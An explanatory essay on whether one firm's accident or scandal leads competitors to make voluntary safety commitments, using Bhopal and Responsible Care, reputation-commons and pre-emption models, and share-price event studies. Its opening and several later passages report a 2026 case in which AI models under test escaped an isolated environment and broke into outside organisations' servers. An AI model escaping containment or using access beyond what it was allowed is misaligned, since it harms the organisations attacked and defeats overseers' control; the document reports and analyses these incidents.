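# Do competitors' failures drive voluntary safety commitments in emerging technology industries?

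## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

When a company in a hazardous or fast-moving industry has a serious accident or scandal, its competitors sometimes announce new safety measures that no law requires. In a recent case from the AI industry, OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that AI models being tested had escaped from an isolated computer environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Two days later, its competitor Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of the same thing. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic gave OpenAI's disclosure as its reason for the search, and promised to monitor its tests more closely and add more checks on the outside firms that help run them.

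The same pattern may have occurred in the chemical industry after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, in automated driving after crashes by Uber and Cruise vehicles, and in social media after scandals at Facebook. The question is whether a competitor's failure causes voluntary safety promises or merely comes before them, and whether the promises change how companies run their plants, car fleets or laboratories.

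### What a commitment is, and who makes it

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety, made by one or more firms, that no law required at the time. The failing firm is the company whose accident, scandal or disclosure starts the sequence. A peer firm is a competitor in the same industry that did not have that failure, though it may well have had others. Anthropic, for example, searched and found three break-ins by its own models, the earliest in April.

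A promise counts as voluntary here if no statute required it when it was made, even if an insurer, a large customer or angry residents left the firm very little choice, and even if a later law made it mandatory. Promises also differ from acts. Anthropic's search, which found all three incidents within two days, was an act, while its promise to expand the monitoring of future tests is a commitment, which the company can keep or break.

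Commitments differ in who writes them. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, sorted them by how deeply public authorities take part. At one end are unilateral commitments, where firms set their own targets and decide how to check on them. These include single-company promises and industry codes. A single company can make a promise in days, but it binds nobody else. A code needs agreement among competitors, usually through a trade association, and tends to be loose. Börkey and Lévêque cited a United Nations inventory of 88 environmental codes worldwide, half of them in the chemical industry, and observed that the typical code stated its goals in words rather than numbers and had no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

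Negotiated agreements are different because a government takes part in them. Delmas and Terlaak (2017), in *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, describe firms and regulators bargaining over the terms, and the regulator usually has something to offer. In Germany in the 1990s, industry federations pledged to cut energy use per unit of output by 20 percent, and the federal government announced that it would hold back two planned regulations. Such terms give a firm enough reason to sign whether or not a rival has just had an accident, so negotiated pledges are poor evidence on the effect of rivals' failures. Some also become legally binding. In the Netherlands, a firm can join an environmental covenant voluntarily and then be sued in civil court for breaking it.

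Lyon and Maxwell (2009) distinguish another arrangement, common in the United States, in which the agency writes the programme and firms choose whether to join. Those that join promise a good-faith effort and may get technical help or favourable publicity in return.

A voluntary safety commitment is only one way a firm can respond to a competitor's failure. Desai (2011), in *Mass Media and Massive Failures*, noted that scrutiny after one organisation's failure can spread to others in its field, and that existing research offered little guidance on how they respond. A peer firm can also disclose its own problems, pause the activity that went wrong elsewhere, or advertise its superiority to the failing firm. It can lobby, alone or through its association, to shape or stop the law that the failure has made more likely, or it can stay silent and wait for attention to fade.

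A company can easily combine these responses. Within eight days Anthropic had paused its cybersecurity tests, disclosed its incidents, made its promises and listed the ways in which its case differed from OpenAI's. Lobbying and silence are much harder to observe. A researcher who starts with announcements and works backwards to the accidents before them will therefore find a response to every failure they examine, because they will miss the failures that produced none.

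### Timing, content and conduct

Whether rivals' failures "drive" commitments is at least three questions: whether a failure changed the timing of a commitment, whether it changed the content, and whether the company's conduct changed afterwards. The answers can differ. After a rival's accident, one company may release an already written plan early without changing the text. Another may publish its yearly safety policy on the usual day but rewrite a chapter in response to the accident. In either case, the company's conduct may stay the same.

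Evidence of an effect on timing would show that a peer firm acted sooner than it otherwise would have, or that it would not otherwise have acted at all. Dated drafts, budgets and board minutes could help show this, but outsiders seldom see them. Even the starting date can be unclear. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the week before OpenAI identified its own models as the source, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate escape by another model the day before that identification. Anthropic's reaction therefore took two days, three days or about a week, depending on which event counts as the failure.

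The test of a promise's content is whether it addresses what failed and goes further than the firm's earlier plans. If a driverless-car company makes a pledge on data privacy after a rival's fatal crash, the crash does little to explain the pledge.

Most of the disappointment concerns conduct. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation publicly adopts a policy but its daily work stays the same. In the original account, from the 1970s, organisations adopt the rules and departments that outsiders expect, keep these separate from the actual work, and avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of later research, argues that this gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from a more common one between means and ends.

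The difference matters for anyone checking a safety promise. Suppose a car company pledges to put a trained safety driver in every test vehicle. If it leaves seats empty, it has broken its pledge, and a check on whether it did what it promised would reveal that. But if the drivers are all in their seats and cannot react in time to prevent a collision, the company has kept its pledge without making the road safer, and the same check would miss the problem. Börkey and Lévêque found this weakness in one of the stricter chemical industry schemes, in Canada, where assessors monitored whether firms had put the codes into practice but not what the plants emitted.

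There are reasons to expect voluntary commitments to achieve little by default. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* concluded that their environmental effectiveness is "often questionable". Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that firms with a poor record of obeying the law, whose conduct most needs to change, were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. Both findings come mainly from regulation in general rather than from promises made after a rival's accident, so they provide only a starting expectation.

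### Why the order of events does not settle the cause

To answer the question, we would need to compare what a peer firm did after a rival failed with what it would have done over the same months if the rival had not failed and everything else had stayed the same. The difference is the effect of the rival's failure. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done, which is called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance by statistically comparing firms that were more and less exposed to the failure.

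Without such a comparison, a commitment that follows a competitor's failure could have several other explanations. The firm may have already planned it, as may have happened with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's best-known scheme. Responsible Care is commonly traced to Bhopal, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people on 3 December 1984, but Börkey and Lévêque date its start, in Canada, to 1984. Canadian companies therefore either conceived it in the last four weeks of that year or had started before the leak, with earlier accidents in mind.

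Firms that expect regulation also have reason to make safety commitments beforehand, either to make a law unnecessary or to influence its contents. A rival's accident may then affect only when they announce the commitments. The AI companies made their July disclosures while regulation was a possibility. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) mentions an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the month before.

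Or the peer firm may have had a failure of its own. Anthropic began its search before it knew of any break-in by its models, so OpenAI's disclosure is the most likely trigger for the search. But by the time Anthropic published its promises on 30 July, it knew of three incidents involving its own models, and those may explain the promises better than anything that happened at OpenAI. ABC News reported that OpenAI's announcement prompted the search, but it was relaying Anthropic's own account, so the report adds no separate evidence about motive.

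Firms' own accounts deserve some weight. An executive of Dow Chemical, a peer firm in 1984, recalled that Bhopal made everyone see that if another company had an accident, "all of us would be hurt". But the remark, which Barnett and King quote in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), comes from an account that appeared in 1997. By then Responsible Care was the industry's showpiece, and its members had good reason to tell its origins as a story of lessons learned. Barnett and King also warn against what sociologists call "bad functionalism", which is inferring that a problem brought an institution into being because the institution would help solve it. To avoid this, they measured the problem before and after the institution appeared. Even so, they describe themselves as "agnostic" on whether the financial harm they measured from other firms' accidents drove chemical companies to act.

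Historical cases occasionally provide a rough substitute for the missing comparison. Canadian chemical firms developed Responsible Care amid major accidents in Canada and abroad, consumer boycotts and the threat of new legislation. They adopted six codes of practice, and from 1993 four-person teams, half of them from outside the industry, assessed the plants. French firms adopted their version in 1990, with no recent major accident and no law in prospect. They recommended the codes without making them mandatory, and they reported on themselves. Börkey and Lévêque read the contrast as a sign of how much pressure from authorities and the public matters, which seems right for the content of the commitments. But Canada had both the accidents and the threat of law while France had neither, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The French firms still made a commitment after the international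 chemical association recommended the programme to its national members, so commitments can evidently spread that way without a new disaster.

### A promise for reputation's sake can still be kept

The motive for a voluntary safety commitment is a separate matter from whether the commitment is kept. People arguing about these commitments tend to contrast "substantive" ones with "reputational" ones, as if a public-relations motive showed that a promise was empty. After Bhopal, the American chemical industry's association, anxious about its public standing, upgraded Chemtrec, a centre that connects emergency crews with experts on the chemicals in front of them. Those crews get the same advice whatever the association hoped to gain. Managers can also make a promise sincerely and let it lapse when it turns out to cost too much.

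*CSR as Aspirational Talk*, an article on corporate social responsibility, goes further, arguing that a gap between a company's words and its actions can itself stimulate improvement. This is plausible when someone can hold the company to what it said. Otherwise, the gap can persist for years, and the argument provides no way to predict which will happen.

A scheme can also improve an industry's reputation and do little else. Earlier studies reviewed by Barnett and King found that members of Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical firms, although the whole industry benefited from the programme. Barnett and King suggest that the benefit came from outreach and communication, such as plant tours and quick information after an accident, but they did not measure whether members carried out the outreach the programme required.

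### Why an old industry belongs in the comparison

Chemical manufacturing was already an established industry in 1984, with large companies and a strong trade association. From 1990, the association made participation in Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies in automated driving or AI have had far less time to build anything comparable, so what held for chemicals may not hold for them.

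The comparison includes the chemical industry because its record is the longest and best measured. Barnett and King chose the industry because it has frequent accidents of varying severity, one crisis that everyone in it recognised, and a scheme that followed the crisis. Their data cover 735 firms and 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000, with nearly five years before the Bhopal leak, five between the leak and the American version of Responsible Care, and eleven after that. The corresponding period for AI is a matter of months.

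There is also evidence of how firms behaved. Since 1987, American plants above a certain size have had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers can use these figures, which the trade association does not control, to compare firms that joined the scheme with firms that did not. But the reports begin more than two years after Bhopal, and no equivalent plant-by-plant data cover the same companies' releases before it.

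## Why would a firm make promises because another firm failed?

Voluntary safety measures cost money, and a firm can lose business to cheaper rivals if it is the only one paying for them. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) expected purely altruistic self-regulation to be rare, because shareholders would replace the managers responsible or competitors would drive the firm out of business. If firms commit to more safety after a rival fails, the failure has probably changed what safety is worth to them.

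A competitor's failure could lead a firm to make promises in four ways. The public may think less of the whole industry, legislators may start work on a new law, managers may suspect that their own operations have the same fault, and customers may look for a firm they can trust more. These reactions often occur together, but they lead to different expectations about which firms commit, when, and what they promise.

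### A reputation held in common

Most people cannot inspect a chemical plant or read a car's software, so they judge a firm partly by what they know about similar firms. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) argued that this happens only when outsiders see each group member's record imperfectly. They could ignore the group if they saw the record perfectly, and no member would gain by behaving well if they saw none of it.

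Tirole had in mind groups such as the workers of one firm or the officials of one country. Barnett and King credit a 2002 chapter by King, Lenox and Barnett with applying similar logic to whole industries, under the name "reputation commons". The term compares an industry's reputation to a shared pasture or fishery, which any user can damage at everyone's expense. An industry has a reputation commons whenever one firm's actions change how people judge another.

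A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose all firms in an industry work in much the same way, and the public thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this way of working is unsafe. Each firm's chance of an accident in a given year is 10 percent if it is unsafe and 1 percent if it is safe. The public would then put the chance of an accident at any one firm that year at 2.8 percent (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028).

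Now suppose one firm has an accident. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, the chance that the industry's practice is unsafe rises from 0.2 to 0.02 / 0.028, or about 0.71. The expected risk at every other firm rises to 0.71 × 0.10 + 0.29 × 0.01, or about 7.4 percent, even though nothing has changed at those firms.

This holds only if firms resemble one another. If their practices are unrelated, the same accident raises the estimate for the failing firm to 7.4 percent and leaves the estimates for the others at 2.8 percent.

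The calculation also leaves out the firms that had no accident. If people took into account that nine other firms had no accident that year, the 0.71 would be 0.51 and the expected risk 5.6 percent. But people tend to overlook those firms. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, cite psychological research in which a group's extreme members disproportionately influenced how observers saw the group. They also report that an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 percent after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Even if people counted every firm, recovery would be slow, because with these numbers it takes about 24 accident-free years, added up over all the firms, to cancel the effect of one accident.

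Peer firms can suffer even when outsiders know they differ, because punishing everyone is often simpler. Barnett and King give the example of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The government could not tell which companies had contributed to the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee.

But by the time a peer firm can respond, the accident has already damaged its reputation. Why spend money then? One answer is that the next accident may cost it more. In the calculation above, a second accident would do less harm than the first, raising the expected risk from 7.4 to 9.7 percent, because the public already suspects the worst. Barnett and King expected the opposite. They argued that a major crisis changes how people interpret later events, as when minor lapses in airline security became news after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An Amoco executive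 complained that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 the company had to "live with the sins of our brothers". If Barnett and King are right, a crisis makes it more valuable to prevent accidents anywhere in the industry. (The share-price evidence on this comes in the next section.)

*Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) models how much care a shared reputation induces in an industry of identical firms. Each firm decides whether to pay C for a precaution that removes all risk of an accident. A firm that does not pay has an accident with probability P, and if it has one, it expects to owe damages of L. In the standard economic model of accident law, the firm takes care if C is less than PL. Baniak and Grajzl add a loss that every firm suffers when any firm has an accident. With j accidents in the industry, this loss is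 ½αj² + βj for each firm, where α and β measure how severely outsiders punish the industry as a whole.

If m of the other firms are taking no precautions, a firm does best to take care when

C − PL < αP²m + ½αP + βP

The left side is the cost of the precaution minus the damages it avoids. The right side is the firm's own share of the harm to the industry's reputation that the precaution prevents. The firm ignores the harm it spares its competitors.

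Because α is positive, the right-hand side grows with m. Each additional accident does more damage than the one before, so a firm gains more from avoiding an accident of its own when its competitors are careless. That gain shrinks as competitors become careful, so identical firms can end up behaving differently, with some taking precautions and the rest relying on those precautions.

Suppose there are five firms, with P = 0.1, C = 11.5, L = 20, α = 100 and β = 20. The left-hand side is 9.5 and the right-hand side is 7 + m. Two firms take precautions, since each faces three careless competitors and avoids a loss of 10, which is more than 9.5. The other three each face two careless competitors and would avoid a loss of only 9, so they don't take precautions. If a crisis then makes the public harsher, raising β to 50, the right-hand side becomes 10 + m and all five firms take precautions.

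That is roughly how people explain safety reforms after a competitor's disaster, but two parts of the explanation come from outside the model. Baniak and Grajzl's firms decide once, with no accident beforehand, so the rise in β has to be assumed. Their firms can also protect the industry's reputation only by preventing accidents, whereas real firms can buy advertising or publish a code. The model is therefore better at explaining why a firm might take more care than why it would make a promise.

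Baniak and Grajzl show that a shared reputation can make up for weak liability law by leading firms to take precautions that the threat of damages alone would not. But it can also push firms to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

Tirole's model leads to a more pessimistic conclusion. In it, employers decide how far to trust a worker based on an imperfect record of the worker's past and on the group's conduct. Suppose the gains from cheating are unusually large for one period, and everyone who can be tempted cheats. Their records are now spoiled, so they have less to lose by cheating again. Their conduct also makes employers suspicious of newcomers with clean records. Because honesty earns the newcomers little trust, they start cheating too. Corruption can therefore continue after everyone from the original group has left.

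In an industry, this means a bad enough accident could weaken a peer firm's reasons to spend on safety. If the public will distrust every firm for years no matter what each one does, the spending won't earn trust. It is still worthwhile if it prevents accidents that would cost the firm more than the spending does, as in Baniak and Grajzl's model, or if outsiders can see at least some of the improvement.

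Some industries face more public pressure than others. King, Lenox and Barnett, as Baniak and Grajzl quote them, expected less pressure where the people affected are numerous, distant and unlike one another, since they find it harder to act together. They also expected less pressure on concentrated industries, which have the market power to resist it, and on firms early in the chain of production, whose products the public rarely sees. This would make a car company more likely to respond than a maker of industrial solvents. It also makes the chemical industry harder to explain, because much of its output goes to other manufacturers. However, chemical plants have neighbours, and communities can refuse them sites, so the industry is still exposed to public pressure.

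### Heading off a law

A disaster also makes a new law more likely, which gives firms a reason to regulate themselves in the hope of preventing or softening it. Economists call this pre-emption. According to Lenox, the American chemical industry's association gave pre-emption as one reason for Responsible Care, arguing that self-regulation could cut pollution at a lower cost to companies and society than government rules.

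An example with invented numbers shows why the timing would depend on a rival's failure. Suppose a law would cost each firm 50, and a joint code of practice would cost each firm 6 and make the law 40 percent less likely. In quiet times, the probability of a law is 0.1. The code would lower it to 0.06, saving each firm an average of 0.04 × 50 = 2. This is less than the 6 each firm would spend on the code, so the firms don't adopt it.

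Then one company has a serious accident and the probability of a law rises to 0.5. The same code now lowers it to 0.3 and saves each firm 0.2 × 50 = 10, for the same cost of 6. The firms adopt the code because the law has become more likely, not because they have become more concerned about safety or learned anything about the hazard. They would adopt it at any probability above 0.3, whether an accident, an election or a newspaper campaign had raised it.

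The 40 percent figure is the weakest part of the calculation, since firms can only guess how much a code will impress legislators. At a probability of 0.5, the code is worth its cost only if it makes the law at least 24 percent less likely. Legislators also don't have to check whether the code reduces accidents. If a code that firms ignore impresses them as much as one that firms follow, this motive gives firms no reason to spend money on following it.

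### Why each firm would rather leave it to the others

Each firm decides for itself whether to take part, although the calculation so far has treated the industry as making a single decision. A firm that stays out still benefits if the law does not pass. Benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it is called free riding.

Suppose there are five firms and each contributes an equal part of the code's effect. Each firm that joins then reduces the probability of a law by 0.04, a fifth of the total reduction. That saves the firm 2, but joining costs it 6. Each firm should therefore stay out whatever the others do, so the code fails even though all five would be better off with it. Greater fear of the law does not easily solve this. At a probability of 0.5, the law would have to cost each firm more than 150, three times as much as before, for a firm to gain by joining alone.

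The result changes if firms can make their participation depend on one another's. Suppose four of the five agree that the code takes effect only if all four sign. Each then saves 8 and pays 6. If any of the four refuses, the code does not take effect and that firm loses the 8. The fifth firm saves 8 and pays nothing, which the others may resent, but each of them still gains 2. Lenox describes a similar theoretical result by Segerson and Dawson, in which some firms stay in a scheme for fear that it will collapse. He also reports evidence that a critical number of firms sustained the Responsible Care programme although each would have gained by leaving. The firms that stayed out tended to be small or to have little of their production in chemicals.

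Joining a scheme is also different from improving safety, and Lenox sorts firms by both. Leaders join and improve, loners improve without joining, laggards join without improving, and free riders do neither. A list of signatories therefore mixes leaders with laggards and leaves out loners. A scheme that admits anyone may attract the firms that most need its reputation, a problem called adverse selection.

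Rivalry makes agreement harder still. Yue and Ingram point out that the most similar firms are both the most likely to share a reputation and the closest competitors. After a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte, California, some of the state's clothing companies tried to form an anti-sweatshop alliance with their main competitors. The attempts failed because the competitors suspected the companies of trying to gain an advantage over them.

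Yue and Ingram think that industries can overcome free riding if they can punish and exclude offenders. Their example is the New York Clearing House Association, an organisation of commercial banks. During a panic, depositors' doubts about one bank spread to others, so each bank had a stake in its competitors' prudence. The association could inspect, penalise and expel its members, and could measure what each bank contributed to the common protection and drew from it. The banks were also a close-knit group that had cooperated before.

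Most modern industries have weaker ways to punish careless members. Lobstermen in New England cut the buoys from the traps of neighbours who overfish, as Lenox notes, but a chemical company cannot legally sabotage a careless competitor. Competition law also restricts boycotts and fines among rivals, and a firm that dislikes its punishment can leave the scheme. Tirole's explanation of why workers protect their employer's reputation relied on the employer's power to dismiss them. A trade association can expel a chemical company, but the company can keep making chemicals, and its next accident could still damage the whole industry's reputation.

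### Finding the same fault at home

A rival's accident also gives a firm technical information. If two plants use the same valve and the valve causes one to explode, the manager of the other learns of a danger that years of safe operation had not revealed. That manager has reason to replace the valve even if no customer, neighbour or legislator ever hears about it.

Banks provide some evidence that organisations learn this way. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether other institutions' troubles helped American commercial banks survive. The failures and near-failures of local banks and savings institutions helped more than those of distant ones, which fits the idea that people learn most from cases they can examine closely and apply to themselves. Banks also learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their outright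 failures. This limits what companies can learn from each other about safety, because they seldom publicise near-accidents. The study also measured survival, which a bank can achieve without becoming safer for its customers.

Research on rocket launches is better known but less direct. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how organisations learn from success and from failure. The data, summarised in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail afterwards than those that had not. A year later, they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures and 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. These figures concern an organisation's own failures, so applying them to competitors' failures requires assuming that firms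 learn from both in the same way.

Another problem is that a common statistical method in this field can find learning from failure where there is none. The method predicts each outcome from the running totals of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use the method, applied it to artificial data in which every attempt had a 1 percent chance of failing, whatever had happened before. The method still found statistically significant learning from failure, and in a thousand repetitions it almost never gave the correct answer of no effect.

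Part of the reason is arithmetic. Between one failure and the next, the total number of failures stays the same while the number of successes rises, and the run always ends in a failure. The method therefore associates more successes with a greater risk of failure, and each new failure with the run of successes that follows it.

The article's corrected analysis of more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States found no direct evidence of learning. When a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient at the same hospital had, if anything, a higher risk of dying. This makes Madsen and Desai's result weaker support for learning than its significance levels suggest, but does not refute it, because their additional controls may have reduced the problem.

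According to an article in The Space Review, the rocket industry usually found out what had gone wrong after a failure but had trouble applying the knowledge to other cases. In one case, engineers introduced new procedures and special tools after launch preparations had damaged a vehicle's wiring, but the same thing happened twelve years later. If applying such lessons is hard within one organisation, it should be harder between competitors, who may have different designs and lawyers advising them to say little.

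Organisations also ignore their own warnings. In the year before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost with its crew of seven, the shuttle *Atlantis* shed a piece of insulating foam during launch. NASA did little to follow up because the *Atlantis* mission had succeeded, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). After *Columbia*, an investigation recommended 29 changes. A competitor's disaster may similarly prompt a firm to act on near-accidents it has been overlooking, by showing where they can lead.

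If a firm is learning from a competitor's failure, we would expect it to check whether it has the same fault, and Anthropic's search of its own test records is consistent with this. Any changes that follow should address that particular fault, and they should appear at organisations with the same equipment or methods, including some in other industries. But learning explains repairs better than it explains promises. A firm that has found a dangerous valve can replace it quietly, and an announcement might invite questions about how long the valve had been there, so a firm that publicises the repair probably has some further reason.

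### Standing apart from the failing firm

One reason is to be recognised as safer than the competitor that failed. Saying so is not enough, because an unsafe firm can say the same. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analysed the same problem in hiring, where workers know more about their own ability than employers do. Employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, when less able workers find it so much harder to complete that it is not worth getting.

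A safety commitment can separate safe firms from unsafe ones only if it costs a safe firm less than the firm gains by being believed, and costs an unsafe firm more than it would gain. Opening a plant to outside inspectors may meet this condition. A safe firm pays the inspectors' fees and loses some staff time, while an unsafe firm would also have to rebuild part of the plant or let the inspectors report what they found. A statement that safety is the company's highest priority costs both kinds of firm the same, so the public can't use it to tell them apart.

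The rival's failure gives a safe firm more to gain from proving that it is safe. In the earlier calculation, the public expected a 2.8 percent risk at an ordinary firm before the accident and 7.4 percent afterwards, while a firm known to be safe had a risk of 1 percent. Proof of safety would therefore lower a firm's perceived risk by 1.8 percentage points before the accident and 6.4 points after it. Suppose each point is worth 1 to the firm, and an inspection costs a safe firm 4 and an unsafe firm 12. Before the accident, no firm volunteers for inspection. Afterwards, a safe firm volunteers because the gain exceeds the cost. An unsafe firm still does not, since even lowering its perceived risk from 10 percent to 1 percent would be worth only 9.

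This requires the public to accept that firms can differ. If people believe the whole industry works the same way, as in the earlier calculation, they may read a good inspection report as luck. A firm that wants to stand apart must first argue that its methods are different, which is easier for a company with a different technology than for one that buys from the same suppliers as the firm that failed.

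Lenox doubted that individual firms could manage it. Without comparable figures from competitors, outsiders cannot tell whether a firm's published data are good or bad, and activists may target the firm that publishes because it is the one they can examine. Similarly, Yue and Ingram say that Nike, Gap and Starbucks faced protests over labour conditions even though conditions there were better than at their competitors. Activists sometimes prefer to target responsible companies because they expect those companies to give in. If so, a visible commitment can increase the pressure on the firm that makes it.

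Standing apart also conflicts with repairing the industry's reputation. Barnett (2006), in *Finding a Working Balance Between Competitive and Communal Strategies*, describes firms dividing limited resources between improving their position against rivals and improving the position they share with them. A company that advertises its superior safety record reminds everyone that its competitors may be dangerous. A joint code obscures that difference by giving the best and worst members the same credential. A firm's choice may depend on how much of the industry is under attack, since a safe firm gains little from being the best in an industry that the public wants to close down. *Managing Industry Reputation* notes that firms may set their rivalry aside when the legitimacy of the whole industry is in question.

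### Telling the motives apart

Many commitments fit more than one motive. A chemical company that invites inspectors after a competitor's explosion may be trying to protect the industry, discourage a new law, find a fault or show its own strength. The circumstances can help narrow down the motive. If firms make the same commitment whether or not their country is likely to pass a new law, pre-emption cannot fully explain it. A firm that commits the day after an accident, before anyone knows the cause, can hardly have learned which fault to correct. A wave of new promises after investigators publish the cause would suggest that firms were learning from the accident, especially if they used the same equipment as the firm that failed.

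The table gives what one would expect if each motive operated alone.

| Motive | Which firms commit | When | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Firms that outsiders cannot distinguish from the failing firm, especially those visible to the public | While public attention is high, even if the cause is unknown and no law is in prospect | Visible measures covering the whole industry, not necessarily related to the fault |
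| Pre-emption of law | Firms that the law would cost most, usually through an association; others free ride | When a law becomes more likely, with or without an accident; less once it is certain | A milder version of the expected law, as strict as legislators demand |
| Learning | Firms with similar equipment or methods, including some outside the industry | After the cause becomes known, though a search may begin at once | Inspection and repair of the particular fault, perhaps without any announcement |
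| Costly signal | Safer firms, acting alone, where outsiders accept that firms differ | Soon after the failure, when proof of safety is worth most | Expensive measures that outsiders can check and unsafe firms would not copy |

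## Does one firm's accident cost its competitors money?

The shared-reputation explanation works only if a competitor's accident harms firms that had no accident. Researchers usually test this with share prices, which reflect what investors expect a firm to earn. If investors think a competitor's accident will drive away a firm's customers, raise its insurance premiums or bring stricter laws, the firm's share price should fall within days. Several studies have found such falls, but they were usually small, and some firms' prices rose.

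### Separating the accident from other news

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to accidents. An event study tries to remove those movements by comparing a share's performance with how it would normally have performed. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2017) used an event study to measure how the shares of BMW and of Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, performed after the scandal broke.

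They began by working out how each share normally moved with the market. Using about 250 trading days that ended a month before the scandal, they fitted the line

expected return = a + b × market return

Here b, known as beta, measures how strongly the share follows the market, and a is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market falls by 1 percent one day, the share should fall by 1.2 percent. If the share falls by 4 percent instead, its abnormal return is −2.8 percent, the part of its return that the market's movement does not explain.

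Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over the event window, a few days around the event. From 16 to 22 September, BMW's cumulative abnormal return was −7.2 percent and Daimler's was −11.4 percent.

Abnormal returns are never exactly zero, so the last step is to check whether these were unusually large. BMW's figures imply that its abnormal return on an ordinary day was typically about 1.3 percent, up or down. Random daily movements partly cancel out, so over five days they typically add up to about 3 percent (1.3 × √5). BMW's loss was 2.4 times its typical five-day movement, and Daimler's was 4.2 times its own. Researchers usually treat a ratio above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

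A very short window would miss the reaction to news that emerges slowly, such as the death toll at Bhopal, which took days to become clear, but a long window also picks up reactions to unrelated news. The method also works only for companies whose shares trade publicly and whose share price depends heavily on the business in question. The driverless-car company Waymo, for example, is a small part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so a competitor's crash could hurt Waymo badly but hardly move Alphabet's shares.

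### Chemical shares before and after Bhopal

Barnett and King applied this method to the 735 firms in their study of the American chemical industry. They found 359 possible accidents in a newspaper search and could establish the date, severity and responsible firm for 123. They left out accidents that injured nobody, because these did not affect even the responsible firm's share price. They also left out accidents that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal itself, which was too extreme to compare with the rest. The firms responsible for the remaining 92 lost an average of 1 percent of their value in five days.

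For every accident, Barnett and King then calculated the five-day abnormal return of each of the other firms, which gave them 30,751 observations. They used a regression, a method that estimates how much each circumstance adds to or subtracts from the result. The simplest version that distinguishes the periods is

abnormal return (%) = 0.34 − 0.87 × S − 0.59 × D − 0.34 × ln(injured + 1) + 0.75 × B + 1.02 × R

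S is 1 if the firm has a plant in the same line of business as the accident, D is 1 if an employee died, B is 1 if the accident came before Bhopal, and R is 1 if it came after 1989, when Responsible Care was in place. Otherwise, each is 0.

For an accident between Bhopal and Responsible Care that injured 3.5 employees (the average) and killed none, the terms add up to a loss of about 1 percent for a firm in the same line of business. Barnett and King report 1.1 percent. The loss was about 0.3 percent before Bhopal and close to zero after 1989.

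The increase after Bhopal supports Barnett and King's expectation that a crisis makes later accidents more harmful to the whole industry. Remarks from the time suggest why. A Monsanto director complained that even a minor spill had become front-page news. An insurance broker said that Bhopal had given insurers "an excuse to say no", and that they now treated any operation involving chemicals as another potential Bhopal.

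A loss of 1.1 percent is $11 million for a firm worth $1 billion, and repeated losses could add up. The sample contains roughly 16 accidents from the five years between Bhopal and the code. On average, a firm had a plant in the same line of business for 44 percent of accidents. At that rate, a firm would have faced about seven relevant accidents and lost 7 or 8 percent in total, if its shares did not recover in between.

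### How firm are these figures?

The comparison with the years before Bhopal is the weakest part of the study. Only 4 percent of the observations come from that period, equivalent to about four accidents at the average of 334 firms per accident. These thousand or so share-price movements are not independent, because any other news about chemicals in the same week would have moved many of them together. The estimated difference between the two periods is 0.75 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.32. Even if every observation were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4 points.

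The regressions explain only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in abnormal returns. Share prices respond to many kinds of news, so a small effect can still be real, but the low figure matters for the question of what drives commitments. Abnormal returns in the sample typically differed from the average by nearly 10 percentage points, so a manager watching the firm's own share price after a competitor's accident could not have picked out a loss of 1.1 percent. Barnett and King take no position on whether these losses drove firms to act, but they believe that firms feared what a larger accident would do to their value. That fear is a different motive, which an average over small accidents cannot measure.

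The finding that losses nearly disappeared after 1989 is based on many more accidents, but Responsible Care was not the only thing that had changed. People may have been forgetting Bhopal, though Barnett and King tested for a gradual decline in the losses and found no statistically significant trend. Congress also passed stricter rules on chemical accidents in 1990, so investors may have had less reason to expect the next accident to bring a new law.

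Barnett and King found that accidents became less costly to competitors because of a change in the effect of accidents at member firms of the trade association. The new law alone doesn't explain this, since it should have made accidents at all firms less costly to competitors. Before the code, an accident at a member firm cost other firms 0.81 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Under the code, that difference shifted by 1.08 points in the members' favour. Once the regression accounted for this shift, it showed no significant reduction in the cost of accidents in general.

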